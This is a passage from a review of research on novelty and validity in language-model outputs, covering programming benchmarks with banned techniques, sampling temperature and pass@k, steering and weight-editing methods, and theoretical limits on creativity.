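Almost no human programs met the conditions at this level either, so the test is probably too hard to separate a good model from a poor one. The results therefore don't mean that models made no progress in a year. Scores with one or two bans would be more informative.

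The divergent scores are stranger, ranging from 34% to 100%, compared with 15.3% for GPT-4 in the original paper. Five models scored 100%, meaning their programs shared no detected techniques with the human solutions. One was Mistral-7B, a small model that had failed to produce readable code in one of Lu and colleagues' examples with five banned techniques. Hou and colleagues point out that a failed program can avoid human techniques because it lacks the structure of a working one, and that nonsense would score perfectly. Broken programs or a difference in scoring are more likely explanations for these figures than much greater originality.

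Hou and colleagues also had three experts label the techniques used in each of 60 programs, and the experts agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47). It is therefore less certain whether a program obeyed a ban than whether it passed its tests.

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, used NeoCoder to examine methods for reducing false statements. They tested five models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one method, chain of verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. The method raised the divergent score by up to about 12.5% of its original value in the smallest model and by 2–4% in two others, while convergent scores hardly changed.

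Banerjee and colleagues suggest that convergent and divergent scores may be independent, so that a method could raise one without lowering the other. Their evidence from the NeoCoder problems is weak. Small models solved very few of these problems in 2024, so their convergent scores were already near zero and could hardly fall. Their divergent scores could have risen through programs that didn't work.

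### Bans that leave a known solution

To avoid creating impossible problems for *CreativeBench*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 add bans one at a time. They kept a new ban only if the model could then find a program that passed both the tests and a second model's review. The model had a few attempts, with feedback after each. This produced 551 problems with bans. Another 1,308 problems require a program to combine two areas, such as data processing and graph algorithms.

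The strongest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, solved fewer than 60% of the problems in either group on its first attempt. Scores in this range are far more useful than NeoCoder's zeros. But the problems with bans also differ in other ways from those without, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the bans.

Among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones solved more problems, but the novelty of their programs fell or levelled off. Wang and colleagues measure novelty as a program's distance from a standard solution, using both embeddings and shared strings of characters. The average novelty score includes programs that fail, so smaller models may look more novel partly because they make more mistakes. Letting the model reason before answering clearly helped on problems that banned familiar techniques but had almost no effect on the others.

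One of Wang and colleagues' examples, which they present as real algorithmic creativity, shows how an unfamiliar method can be wrong in a way that is easy to miss. The problem gives a hamburger recipe, the ingredients in stock, their prices and a budget, and asks how many hamburgers someone can make. The usual program uses binary search, which guesses a number, checks the cost, and halves the range of possible answers each time. With binary search forbidden, the model's program calculates a supposed upper limit and then reduces it in ever smaller steps until the cost fits the budget.

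The printed program is incorrect. It sets its limit by adding the number of hamburgers the stock allows to the number the budget would buy if every ingredient had to come from the shop. Because this limit ignores leftover ingredients, it is always affordable but sometimes too low. Suppose the recipe is one piece of bread and one sausage, the stock is ten pieces of bread and no sausages, each item costs 1, and the budget is 10. The right answer is ten, because ten sausages cost 10. But the stock alone makes no hamburgers and a full set of ingredients costs 2, so the program sets the limit at five. Five hamburgers fit the budget, so it returns five without trying lower numbers.

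Either the benchmark's tests missed this fault or the researchers chose an example that had failed the tests. Tests show validity only to the extent that they cover the cases that matter, and an unusual program may fail on inputs that nobody thought to include. NeoCoder has the same risk because it relies on the examples supplied with each problem, about 4.5 on average.

Another example better shows how a ban affects quality. The task is to print a table converting Fahrenheit to Celsius without using loops, the standard formula, formatted printing or an early exit. Qwen2.5-72B replaced the loop with recursion and wrote the factor 5/9 as 1/3 + 2/9. The program is far from the usual one, and nobody would prefer it without those bans. Whether it obeys them is also debatable, because the rules exclude any direct equivalent of the formula.

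### Pass rates with a plain request for novelty

No published experiment appears to compare pass rates on the same programming problems with and without a plain novelty instruction, such as "solve this in an unusual way". The experiment would be simple to run, and it would show whether asking for novelty affects pass rates when no technique is forbidden, which experiments with bans can't show.

The closest comparison comes from *CreativeBench*, where Wang and colleagues used two evolutionary search methods to rewrite the prompts. On problems with banned techniques, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a pass rate of 23.5% and a novelty score of 0.63 with the plain prompt. Prompts from one method raised these to 26.6% and 0.69, and prompts from the other raised them to 27.9% and 0.67. With the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, pass rates rose from 4.1% to 5.2% and 4.7%, while novelty fell slightly. Changing the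 prompt can therefore improve both validity and novelty, at least for one model. But the searches could add any advice that helped, so we cannot tell from these gains what effect asking for novelty has.

Evidence also suggests that models leave many workable approaches unused. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) compared the range of algorithms in programs from 24 models with the range in human solutions. Without special prompting, the models covered about 31% of the human diversity, and the best method for increasing variety raised this to about 70%. People have solved these problems in ways the models miss, so there are working programs for a model to find beyond its usual answer.

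## Sampling temperature and pass rates

Raising the sampling temperature can make a model's less likely solutions more frequent without changing the prompt. Writers on language models often describe temperature as the setting that makes a model creative. It also suits experiments, because researchers can vary it in small steps and keep everything else the same.

### How temperature changes the next token

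A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the sampler converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 4, 2 and 0.

| Token | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
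|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| B | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% |

At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 63.0, so token A has a probability of 54.6/63.0, or about 0.87. At a temperature of 2, the scores are halved to 2, 1 and 0 before the same calculation, and token C becomes almost six times as likely. At temperatures near zero, the top token has almost all the probability. In practice, a temperature of 0 means the sampler always picks the top token.

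Small risks add up over a long output. Suppose one bad token makes a 500-token program fail, and each token has a 0.1% chance of being bad. The program then has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61% chance of containing no bad tokens. If a higher temperature raises the risk per token to 0.5%, that chance falls to 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 8%.

This calculation is too simple because it treats mistakes as independent and permanent. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, point out that one bad token makes further mistakes more likely, although a model sometimes recovers. They measured entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. As they raised the temperature, entropy grew slowly and then jumped. When they made the model follow the text it writes at a temperature of 0, entropy stayed low even at the higher temperatures.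 Flattening the probabilities therefore can't explain the jump by itself, and much of it came from the model continuing odd text it had already written.

### Stories, poems and word lists at different temperatures

In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story" at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. Thirty-six people, most with little experience of writing or reviewing fiction, each rated five of 31 stories on five-point scales. They rated each story's novelty and typicality relative to a reference story, which the model wrote by always picking the most likely token. They also rated how well the text held together and how easy it was to follow.

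An increase of 1 in temperature raised the novelty rating by about 0.31 points and lowered coherence, or how easy a story is to follow, by about 0.24 points. Typicality and cohesion did not clearly change. Peeperkorn and colleagues call the link with novelty weak and the link with incoherence moderate. They based those labels on how much of the variation in ratings their whole statistical model explained, including differences between raters, so the labels do not mean that temperature affected coherence more than novelty. Both effects are small, and the effect on coherence only just reached statistical significance.

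The researchers also compared embeddings of 100 stories at each temperature. Stories generated at higher temperatures were not much further from the reference story than those generated at lower temperatures. A higher temperature mainly made a small batch more likely to include something different.

This result is old and comes from one model and one prompt, with at most five rated stories per temperature. The sampler also chose from only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which kept the text readable at the highest temperatures. A request for a story sets almost no constraints, so coherence was the experiment's closest measure of validity.

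Padmakumar and colleagues tested tasks with more rules. They ran the base version of OLMo-7B at five temperatures and calculated a combined score of originality and quality for each. The figures below use five-word sequences to measure originality.

| Temperature | Stories: quality | Stories: combined | Poetry: quality | Poetry: combined | MacGyver: quality | MacGyver: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
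| 0.5 | 0.743 | 0.403 | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.394 |
| 0.75 | 0.786 | 0.437 | 0.368 | 0.176 | 0.454 | 0.435 |
| 1 | 0.766 | 0.477 | 0.394 | 0.258 | 0.458 | 0.434 |
| 1.5 | 0.564 | 0.459 | 0.358 | 0.330 | 0.373 | 0.416 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.302 | 0.307 | 0.327 | 0.287 | 0.370 |

As temperature increases, the combined score rises and then falls on every task, but it peaks at a temperature of about 1 on stories, 1.5 on poetry and between 0.75 and 1 on the household problems. Measuring originality with four-word sequences moves the peak to 1.5 on stories, and on poetry the score is still rising at 2.

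Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 improved both quality and originality on all three tasks. This may be specific to base models, which tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures. The usual trade-off between quality and originality appeared above 1. Between 1 and 2, quality fell by 63% on stories, 37% on household problems and 22% on poetry. Stories run to several paragraphs and poetry answers to one line, so the pattern is consistent with errors building up with length, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

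Later models respond less uniformly to temperature. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, gave 15 models two word-based tests at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and, where possible, 1.5. In one test, the model lists ten nouns as different from one another as possible, and its score is the average distance between the embeddings of the first seven valid words. Some model families scored higher as the temperature rose and others lower. No family at any temperature beat a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary, so a high score on this test doesn't show whether a model is creative or merely random.

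Nakajima and colleagues therefore designed another version in which the words must also relate to a cue. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's list included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Raising the temperature barely changed the novelty of lists from several larger models, such as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but increased it more for smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. At every setting, each model's words were closer to the cue than random words were. The researchers suspect that the larger models' later training narrowed their range of answers in a way temperature cannot undo, but they did not test this by varying the training.

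Some of the damage at high temperatures does not show in these scores, because the researchers dropped invalid lists before scoring. At a temperature of 1.5, they rejected GPT-4's answers to 68 of the 539 cues (12.6%) and could not reliably extract answers from the Llama 3.1 models. The scoring is automatic, although the paper's subtitle calls the evaluation "human-based". Eleven people also wrote lists, but these served only as a rough comparison.

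### Measuring success over several attempts

A lower success rate per attempt matters less to someone who can test many attempts and keep one that works. For programs, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all the tests. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model's score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Since nobody knows *p* exactly, researchers have to estimate pass@k from a sample. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generate *n* programs for each problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the number *c* that pass. Their unbiased estimate for one problem is:

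pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* programs in which every program fails. If one of five programs is correct, six of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.4. Putting the observed success rate of 1/5 into the simpler formula gives 0.36, and that formula's estimates are too low on average.

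Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, on 164 hand-written problems, using 200 samples per problem. For a version with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt (pass@1) and 0.8 for a hundred (pass@100). Codex-S, which had further training on correct standalone functions, did best at 0 for one attempt and 1 for a hundred. The researchers suggest that Codex-S needs a higher temperature for a hundred attempts because its programs vary less.

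These gains depend on having tests to pick out the working program. With 100 samples per problem, the largest Codex-S model produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token instead of running tests, their choice was correct for only 44.5% of the problems.

### Why more attempts can favour a higher temperature

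A made-up example with two problems shows how the best temperature for pass@k can depend on k. A cool sampler always solves the first problem and never solves the second. A warm sampler solves the first on half its attempts and the second on a tenth of them. The table gives the average pass@k over the two problems.

| Attempts per problem | Cool sampler | Warm sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
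| 2 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The cool sampler gains nothing from extra attempts because it solves one problem and fails the other every time. After ten attempts, the warm sampler has almost certainly solved the first problem (1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 0.999) and has probably solved the second (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65). The warm sampler is worse for someone who takes a single answer but better for someone who can test three or more.

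On each problem separately, the better sampler stays the same however many attempts there are. The cool one is at least as good on the first problem, and the warm one is better on the second. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) builds on this point, which earlier researchers had noticed. The best temperature for a whole benchmark changes with the number of attempts because the benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. The usual explanation is that more attempts reward variety, but for a single problem with independent attempts, variety helps only if it raises the total probability of a correct answer.

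A small increase in a problem's success rate *p* raises its pass@k by *k*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ times that increase. At ten attempts, this factor is about 0.02 for a problem the model solves half the time and 3.9 for one it solves a tenth of the time. The same small improvement therefore raises pass@10 nearly 200 times as much on the harder problem, although it raises pass@1 equally on both.

Jeong proves that the best temperature cannot fall as the number of attempts, *k*, grows if the benchmark score has a single peak as the temperature changes and raising the temperature helps harder problems more, or hurts them less, in proportion to their current success rates. Without these conditions, it can fall. In one of Jeong's examples, a fifth of the problems start easy and get harder as the temperature rises from 0 to 1, while the rest start hard and get easier. For one attempt, the best temperature is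 1 because it helps most problems. But at that temperature the formerly easy problems are the hard ones, with a success rate of 10%. More attempts give these problems more weight, so the best temperature falls to 0.72 at three attempts and approaches 0.42 as *k* grows.

These results are theoretical, and Jeong ran no models. A simplified calculation in the same paper suggests that a higher temperature makes correct answers more frequent when they score lower than the model's average output, and rarer when they are already the model's most likely answers. Raising the temperature should therefore help most on problems where the model's usual answer is wrong and a less likely one is right.

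### Repeated sampling in newer models

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured success rates for each question separately. They tested four open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2.

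Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. Either the model always succeeded at a temperature of 0 and did worse as the temperature rose, or it always failed at 0, improved up to some temperature and then declined. The cool sampler's success rates of 1 and 0 in the example above are therefore realistic, since a model at zero temperature gives the same answer every time. On many questions of the second kind, a little randomness was enough to move the model away from its wrong answer.

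Du and colleagues also found that the best temperature rises with the number of samples. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on mathematics problems and took its most common answer as the final one. The best temperature range hardly changed after about 32 samples, and it was higher for models with more training on the task. They suggest temperatures of 0.9 to 1.1 for such specialised models and 0.5 to 0.7 for general ones. Even when tests can be used to select the best sample, a higher temperature doesn't always help. In code-generation experiments reported in *S* (2025), raising the temperature to 0.7 improved performance, but raising it further to 0.95 did not, and some models got worse.

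If different questions need different temperatures, sampling at several temperatures might work better than using any single one. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 samples at each of several temperatures from 0 to 1.2 and compared the pooled results with 1,024 samples at 0.6 alone. The pooled results also came from more samples, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of mixing temperatures.

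Orly and colleagues compared mixing temperatures with using a single temperature, giving both the same number of attempts. The best possible mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of *k*. When they let the single temperature change with *k*, most of that advantage disappeared. Splitting attempts between two temperatures gives each question only half its attempts at the setting that suits it. On hard questions, splitting helps only if attempts at a compromise temperature succeed less than half as often as attempts at the ideal one.

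The two-problem example behaves the same way. With three attempts, one cool and two warm attempts score 0.60, slightly better than three warm attempts at 0.57. With ten attempts, replacing one warm attempt with a cool one lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.81, because the warm attempts already solve the first problem almost every time, so the swap mainly removes a warm attempt at the second.

The temperature that works best for *k* attempts depends mainly on questions that take roughly *k* attempts to solve, because much easier questions get solved at almost any reasonable temperature and much harder ones stay unsolved. When Orly and colleagues heavily distorted the mix of easy and hard questions used for tuning, performance usually fell by less than 10%.

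### Why temperature is not a novelty instruction

In the three-token example, A is the most likely token and C the least likely at every temperature. A novelty instruction can change that order because it changes the prompt and therefore the scores. If the prompt asks the model to avoid the obvious answer, C might get the highest score. Raising the temperature only shifts probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, so it makes C more likely whether C is the first word of an ingenious algorithm or a misspelt variable name.

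Temperature also applies to every token. A programmer who wants an unusual algorithm wants the model to make one or two unusual choices, not to vary the brackets or variable names. An instruction to use an unusual algorithm can leave those routine tokens almost as predictable as before, but a higher temperature makes them all less predictable.

A fall in pass rates at high temperatures is a poor guide to how an instruction to be novel would affect them. The instruction might lower pass rates less, because the syntax stays intact. But it might lower them more when the model gets repeated attempts. At a high temperature, the model still writes the familiar solution some of the time, so ten attempts will probably include it. A firm instruction to be unusual could remove that solution from all ten, and extra attempts would not help if it was the only solution the model could get right.

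### Which reasoning models still accept a temperature

Several commercial reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, no longer let users choose the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in a software company's support thread, *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model*. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, confirms the removal. OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7, whose remaining control sets how much effort the model puts into a response, not how varied its responses are.

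OpenAI's GPT-5 mini accepted only the default temperature of 1, judging by an error message that a user posted in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*. The programmer henry-fung reports in *feat(openai/azure): enable temperature when reasoning_effort=none* that the later GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 accept a temperature if the user turns reasoning off. The older models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accept either a temperature or a cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens, but not both, according to AWS's *Request and Response*.

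Much of this evidence comes from customers and resellers, and models released since then may behave differently. People who run open-weight reasoning models themselves can still set the temperature, as Orly and colleagues did with GPT-OSS 20B. Users of a closed model with a fixed temperature can sample several answers, but they have to change the prompt to make each one less familiar.

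## Steering, training and theoretical explanations

The prompts that lowered OLMo's quality were long and contained advice the model could not follow, so their wording may have caused some of the decline. Researchers can rule this out by keeping the prompt the same and changing the model. When they have done so, originality has still risen as practicality has fallen, although some kinds of training improve both.

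### Separate controls for novelty and feasibility

*LDC* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2024) trained small open models to read a machine learning paper and propose a follow-up idea. The researchers used conference reviews to build three reward models, which predict an idea's scores for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness (how likely it is to improve results). They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards higher-scoring outputs, to produce a separate control for each quality.

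Each control is a matrix *W* that changes the model's internal state *M* as it writes:

*M*′ = *M* + ε*WM*

The control does nothing when the weight ε is 0, and higher values push the model further in the direction that earned high scores. The three controls can be added together.

Li and colleagues trained the controls separately because the goals may conflict. Suppose that raising novelty means moving the model's parameters by [−1, 0], feasibility by [1, 0] and effectiveness by [0, 1]. The average of the three is [0, 1/3], so training on the combined score would improve only effectiveness. This example is hypothetical and isn't evidence that the goals conflict.

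Expert ratings by Si and colleagues had suggested a conflict. To test whether it was real, Li and colleagues increased the novelty weight. GPT-4 scored the ideas from 1 to 10, using related papers to help judge novelty.

| Novelty weight | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 4 increased novelty by 0.9 points and lowered feasibility by 1.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowered feasibility without increasing novelty. On the feasibility scale, a 6 means someone could carry out the idea in a month or two with reasonable planning and limited computing power, and a 5 means it would take careful planning and some changes. The strongest setting therefore made the average idea harder to carry out but not impossible.

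Li and colleagues trained the control at a weight of 1, so the higher settings are outside what the model was trained on. Some of the lost feasibility may come from that mismatch rather than from novelty itself. The exact size of the loss is also uncertain, because the paper's main results give the novelty control on its own a feasibility score of 5.3, not 6.1, at what appears to be the same setting.

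Those main results also include a way to improve both scores. The table shows Llama 3 8B after reinforcement learning.

| Controls in use | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Novelty only | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Feasibility only | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| All three, adjusted for each sentence | 6.2 | 6.4 |

Either control alone moves the model along the frontier, but using all three improves both measures and so shifts the frontier outward. A small extra network sets the weights for each sentence, giving more weight to novelty when the model describes its method and to feasibility when it plans the experiment. A research idea can combine an unusual method with an ordinary experiment, so adding novelty only where it is useful removes part of the trade-off.

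Fifteen experts who rated ideas based on 30 of the papers also scored the full system higher than the model without controls, at 5.7 against 5.2 for novelty and 6.4 against 5.7 for feasibility. The experts agreed well with one another on feasibility but only moderately on novelty (Fleiss' kappa of 0.70 and 0.41). They spent about three minutes on each evaluation, and nobody carried out the ideas.

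### Editing a model's weights

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, edited weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, without training it any further. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and on contrasting ones, such as "Be precise".
2. Score each weight's importance for each set of prompts by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals that reach it.
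3. Pick out the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the others.
4. Multiply those weights by 1 + α, where α sets the strength of the edit.

They tried this on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the test that asks for ten unrelated nouns, the edited models reached the 94th percentile of human scores on average. The unedited models reached only the 88th when given creative examples in the prompt.

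In a larger experiment, 720 people rated either unusual uses for everyday objects or challenges for a game show. The edits made the unusual uses more original by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and more surprising by 0.43, but also less useful. One highly rated answer from an edited model turns a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out its pages and gluing in strips of wood. Raters scored it more than one standard deviation above their own average for originality and 0.42 standard deviations below it for utility. Edited and unedited models received the same prompts, so confusing instructions cannot explain the loss of usefulness.

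Schapiro and colleagues argue that the loss of utility reflects a trade-off already present in the unedited models. Across those models' answers, utility had a correlation of −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise. These correlations compare different answers, so they do not measure the effect of the edits. Raters may also have marked a use as less useful simply because it was strange, since nobody tried any of the uses. The pattern is not universal, since Chan and Schunn found no correlation between novelty and feasibility in ideas that people had chosen to post.

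To see whether the edits shifted the frontier, the researchers compared hypervolumes. A hypervolume is the size of the region of scores that at least one answer equals or exceeds on every measure. With two measures, answers that score (2, 4) and (4, 2) cover an area of 12, counting from zero. Adding an answer that scores (3, 3) raises the area to 13, although it is not the best on either measure. The edited models' hypervolume across originality, surprise and utility was 15.2% larger. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18); a gap at least this large would appear about 18% of the time if the edits had no effect. The best answers may have improved, but the results were too noisy to be sure.

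The edits also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 3.13 percentage points. Schapiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by not editing weights that were important for MMLU questions, but accuracy fell by another 0.71 points, even though this version changed only about half as many weights. They conclude that the same weights are used for both original thinking and factual recall, but acknowledge that their way of scoring importance might have produced the result. If they are right, it may be hard to make a single model both inventive and accurate, and it would help to generate ideas in one step and select them in another.

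The experiment provides less evidence about outright failures because the researchers used only settings that produced at least 120 usable word lists at every temperature they tested. This excluded edits strong enough to break the output.

### A trade-off in very small models

*Combinatorial Creativity* (Schapiro, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces an artificial task in which a model combines familiar elements in new ways by building a path through a graph of linked concepts. There is no single correct path. Formulas score each path for novelty and utility, so the results do not depend on a grader's taste. The models had roughly 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters.

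For a fixed amount of computing, certain network depths and widths gave the most creative results. The trade-off between novelty and utility remained as the models grew. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that this trade-off may explain why language models propose research ideas that look novel but are hard to put into practice.

In September 2025, the paper's summary described the trade-off as "persistent even at scale". The summary published with the January 2026 version instead describes the findings as holding "up to the 100M scale", adds that leading models have billions of parameters, and presents the work as a starting point. This narrower claim fits the evidence better. Even the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model is 70 times larger than the largest model in this experiment, and a trade-off among tiny models might shrink or vanish in a model that encodes far more information about which combinations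 work.

### Varshney's mathematical limit

Lav Varshney, who co-wrote both *CreativityNeuro* and *Combinatorial Creativity*, had earlier argued that the trade-off has a mathematical basis. *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (Varshney, 2019) defines a creative product as one that a knowledgeable group judges both novel and good. The University of Illinois described the project's aim as finding limits that apply to any creative system, human or machine, much as information theory sets limits on communication.

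One measure of novelty in this work is Bayesian surprise, which *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) defines as the divergence between someone's beliefs before and after seeing something. If *p* is the earlier set of probabilities and *p*′ the later one, then:

surprise = Σ *p*′(*x*) log(*p*′(*x*) / *p*(*x*))

The more a field already contains, the harder it is for any single addition to be surprising. Suppose a cookbook has nine recipes, eight with basil and one with cardamom, and a cook expects recipes in those proportions. Adding another basil recipe gives a surprise of about 0.0006, while adding a cardamom recipe gives about 0.033, roughly 50 times as much. In a cookbook of 900 recipes with the same proportions, one more cardamom recipe would give only 0.000005.

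The limit itself can be written in a simplified form. A system produces each possible item *a* with probability *P*(*a*), and each item has a surprise *s*(*a*) and a quality *Q*(*a*). The greatest average surprise available at an average quality of at least *q* is:

*S*(*q*) = max Σ *P*(*a*)*s*(*a*), subject to Σ *P*(*a*)*Q*(*a*) ≥ *q*

Raising *q* rules out some ways of choosing items and adds none, so *S*(*q*) either falls or stays the same.

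| Dish | Surprise | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

A cook who needs an average quality of 9 must always serve dish A, which gives an average surprise of 1. If a quality of 8 is enough, alternating A and B raises the average surprise to 3.5. If 7 is enough, always serving B raises it to 6, and if 2 is enough, always serving C raises it to 8.

The argument depends on the assumptions that the set of possible items, their quality scores and the beliefs that determine surprise are all fixed, and that both scores are averages over everything the system produces. Even then, quality does not have to fall. If a fifth dish scored 9 on both measures, the cook could serve it every time without giving up any quality or surprise.

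The limit also applies only to the best a system could do. A cook who has been serving dish D can switch to B and gain in both surprise and quality. A model that gets worse when asked for novelty may also be well inside the frontier, so its losses are not evidence that it has reached a mathematical limit.

### What a good checker changes

Suppose a model asked for surprising dishes produces B, with a quality of 7, once in every five attempts and something inedible, with a quality of 0, the other four times. Its average quality is 1.4. If a checker reliably discards the inedible dishes, only B remains and the average rises to 7. The average was low because the model couldn't distinguish good unusual dishes from bad ones, which the checker can do.

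The checker does not break Varshney's limit, because the dishes that pass still lie on or below the same curve. But the limit does not justify advising a user to avoid asking for novelty, because with a good checker, failures only mean extra attempts, five on average for each dish B. That advice holds again if valid proposals become so rare that finding one takes too many attempts, or if the checker lets bad ones through.

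PsyPost's *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur level creativity* presents a stronger claim about language models, by the creativity researcher David Cropley, that fails more completely. Cropley treats creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty. A probable next word is effective but expected, while an improbable continuation, such as "growling cloud" at the end of a sentence about a cat, is novel but probably nonsense. If effectiveness is *e* and novelty is 1 − *e*, their product is at most 0.25, when both are 0.5.

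The ceiling depends on treating a word's probability as a measure of how well it works. But a whole proposal can be improbable and still work well. A program that a model writes once in a hundred attempts may pass every test, and running the tests can identify it without using its probability. If it does pass, its effectiveness is 1 and its novelty is 0.99, far above the ceiling.

*Calibrated Surprise* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about constraints. It proposes measuring creative quality as mutual information:

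*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

Here *X* is a writer's choice, *Y* is all the constraints on that choice, and *H* is entropy, or uncertainty. If 1,024 words seem equally likely without the constraints (10 bits of uncertainty) and only four fit the constraints (2 bits), the mutual information is 8 bits. On this account, a good choice is hard to predict at first but almost inevitable once a reader knows the constraints, and tight constraints can push a writer towards surprising choices.

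The paper goes too far in treating this as automatic. If a writer always uses the same word, both kinds of uncertainty are zero, and so is the mutual information. Constraints lead to surprising choices only when the usual options don't satisfy them, as in the candle puzzle, where serving as a shelf is not a familiar use of a box.

### Larger and better-trained models

Raising the novelty weight in *LDC* moved a model along its frontier, and the edits in *CreativityNeuro* probably did the same. Better models tend to shift the frontier outward, as Padmakumar and colleagues found with larger and further-trained versions of OLMo. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can be original and valid together. Its benchmark, KOMBINE, covers 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

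In one task, the prompt asks every model to link two unrelated things through a chain of true but uncommon connections. Claude Opus 5 connected radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", Vincent van Gogh and the swirls in *The Starry Night*. A chain is valid only if every link is factual. Its originality is the average distance between the embeddings of the parts the model added and those of the most similar parts in all the models' answers.

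Invalid chains score zero for originality, so dividing average originality by the validity rate gives a rough figure for the valid chains alone.

| Model | Validity rate | Originality, all chains | Originality, valid chains (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 29.8% | 9.7 | 33 |
| Phi-4 | 33.5% | 10.4 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.9% | 21.9 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.7 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.1% | 21.3 | 30 |
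| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 24.6 | 32 |

The validity rate more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, but the valid chains do not become consistently less original. The best models produce more chains that are both original and valid, which is an outward shift. The comparison does not measure the effect of asking any one of these models more strongly for novelty. The validity rates may also be too high, because the fact-checking model was told to accept plausible links even if it could not verify them.

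General ability seems to help less with research ideas than with KOMBINE. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compares creativity scores with results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The correlation was 0.61 for KOMBINE but 0.18 for LiveIdeaBench, which asks for a research idea based on a single keyword. A more capable model makes fewer factual mistakes, which directly raises its KOMBINE score, but a research idea can be free of factual mistakes and still be unoriginal or impractical.

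## Human ratings of novel ideas

Researchers cannot test an idea that exists only as a proposal by running it, as they can with a program, so they ask experts to rate it. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) used such ratings to compare ideas from people and from a language model. The ratings give little support to the claim that more novel ideas are less feasible, although later papers cite the results as evidence for it.

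### How people and a model wrote the ideas

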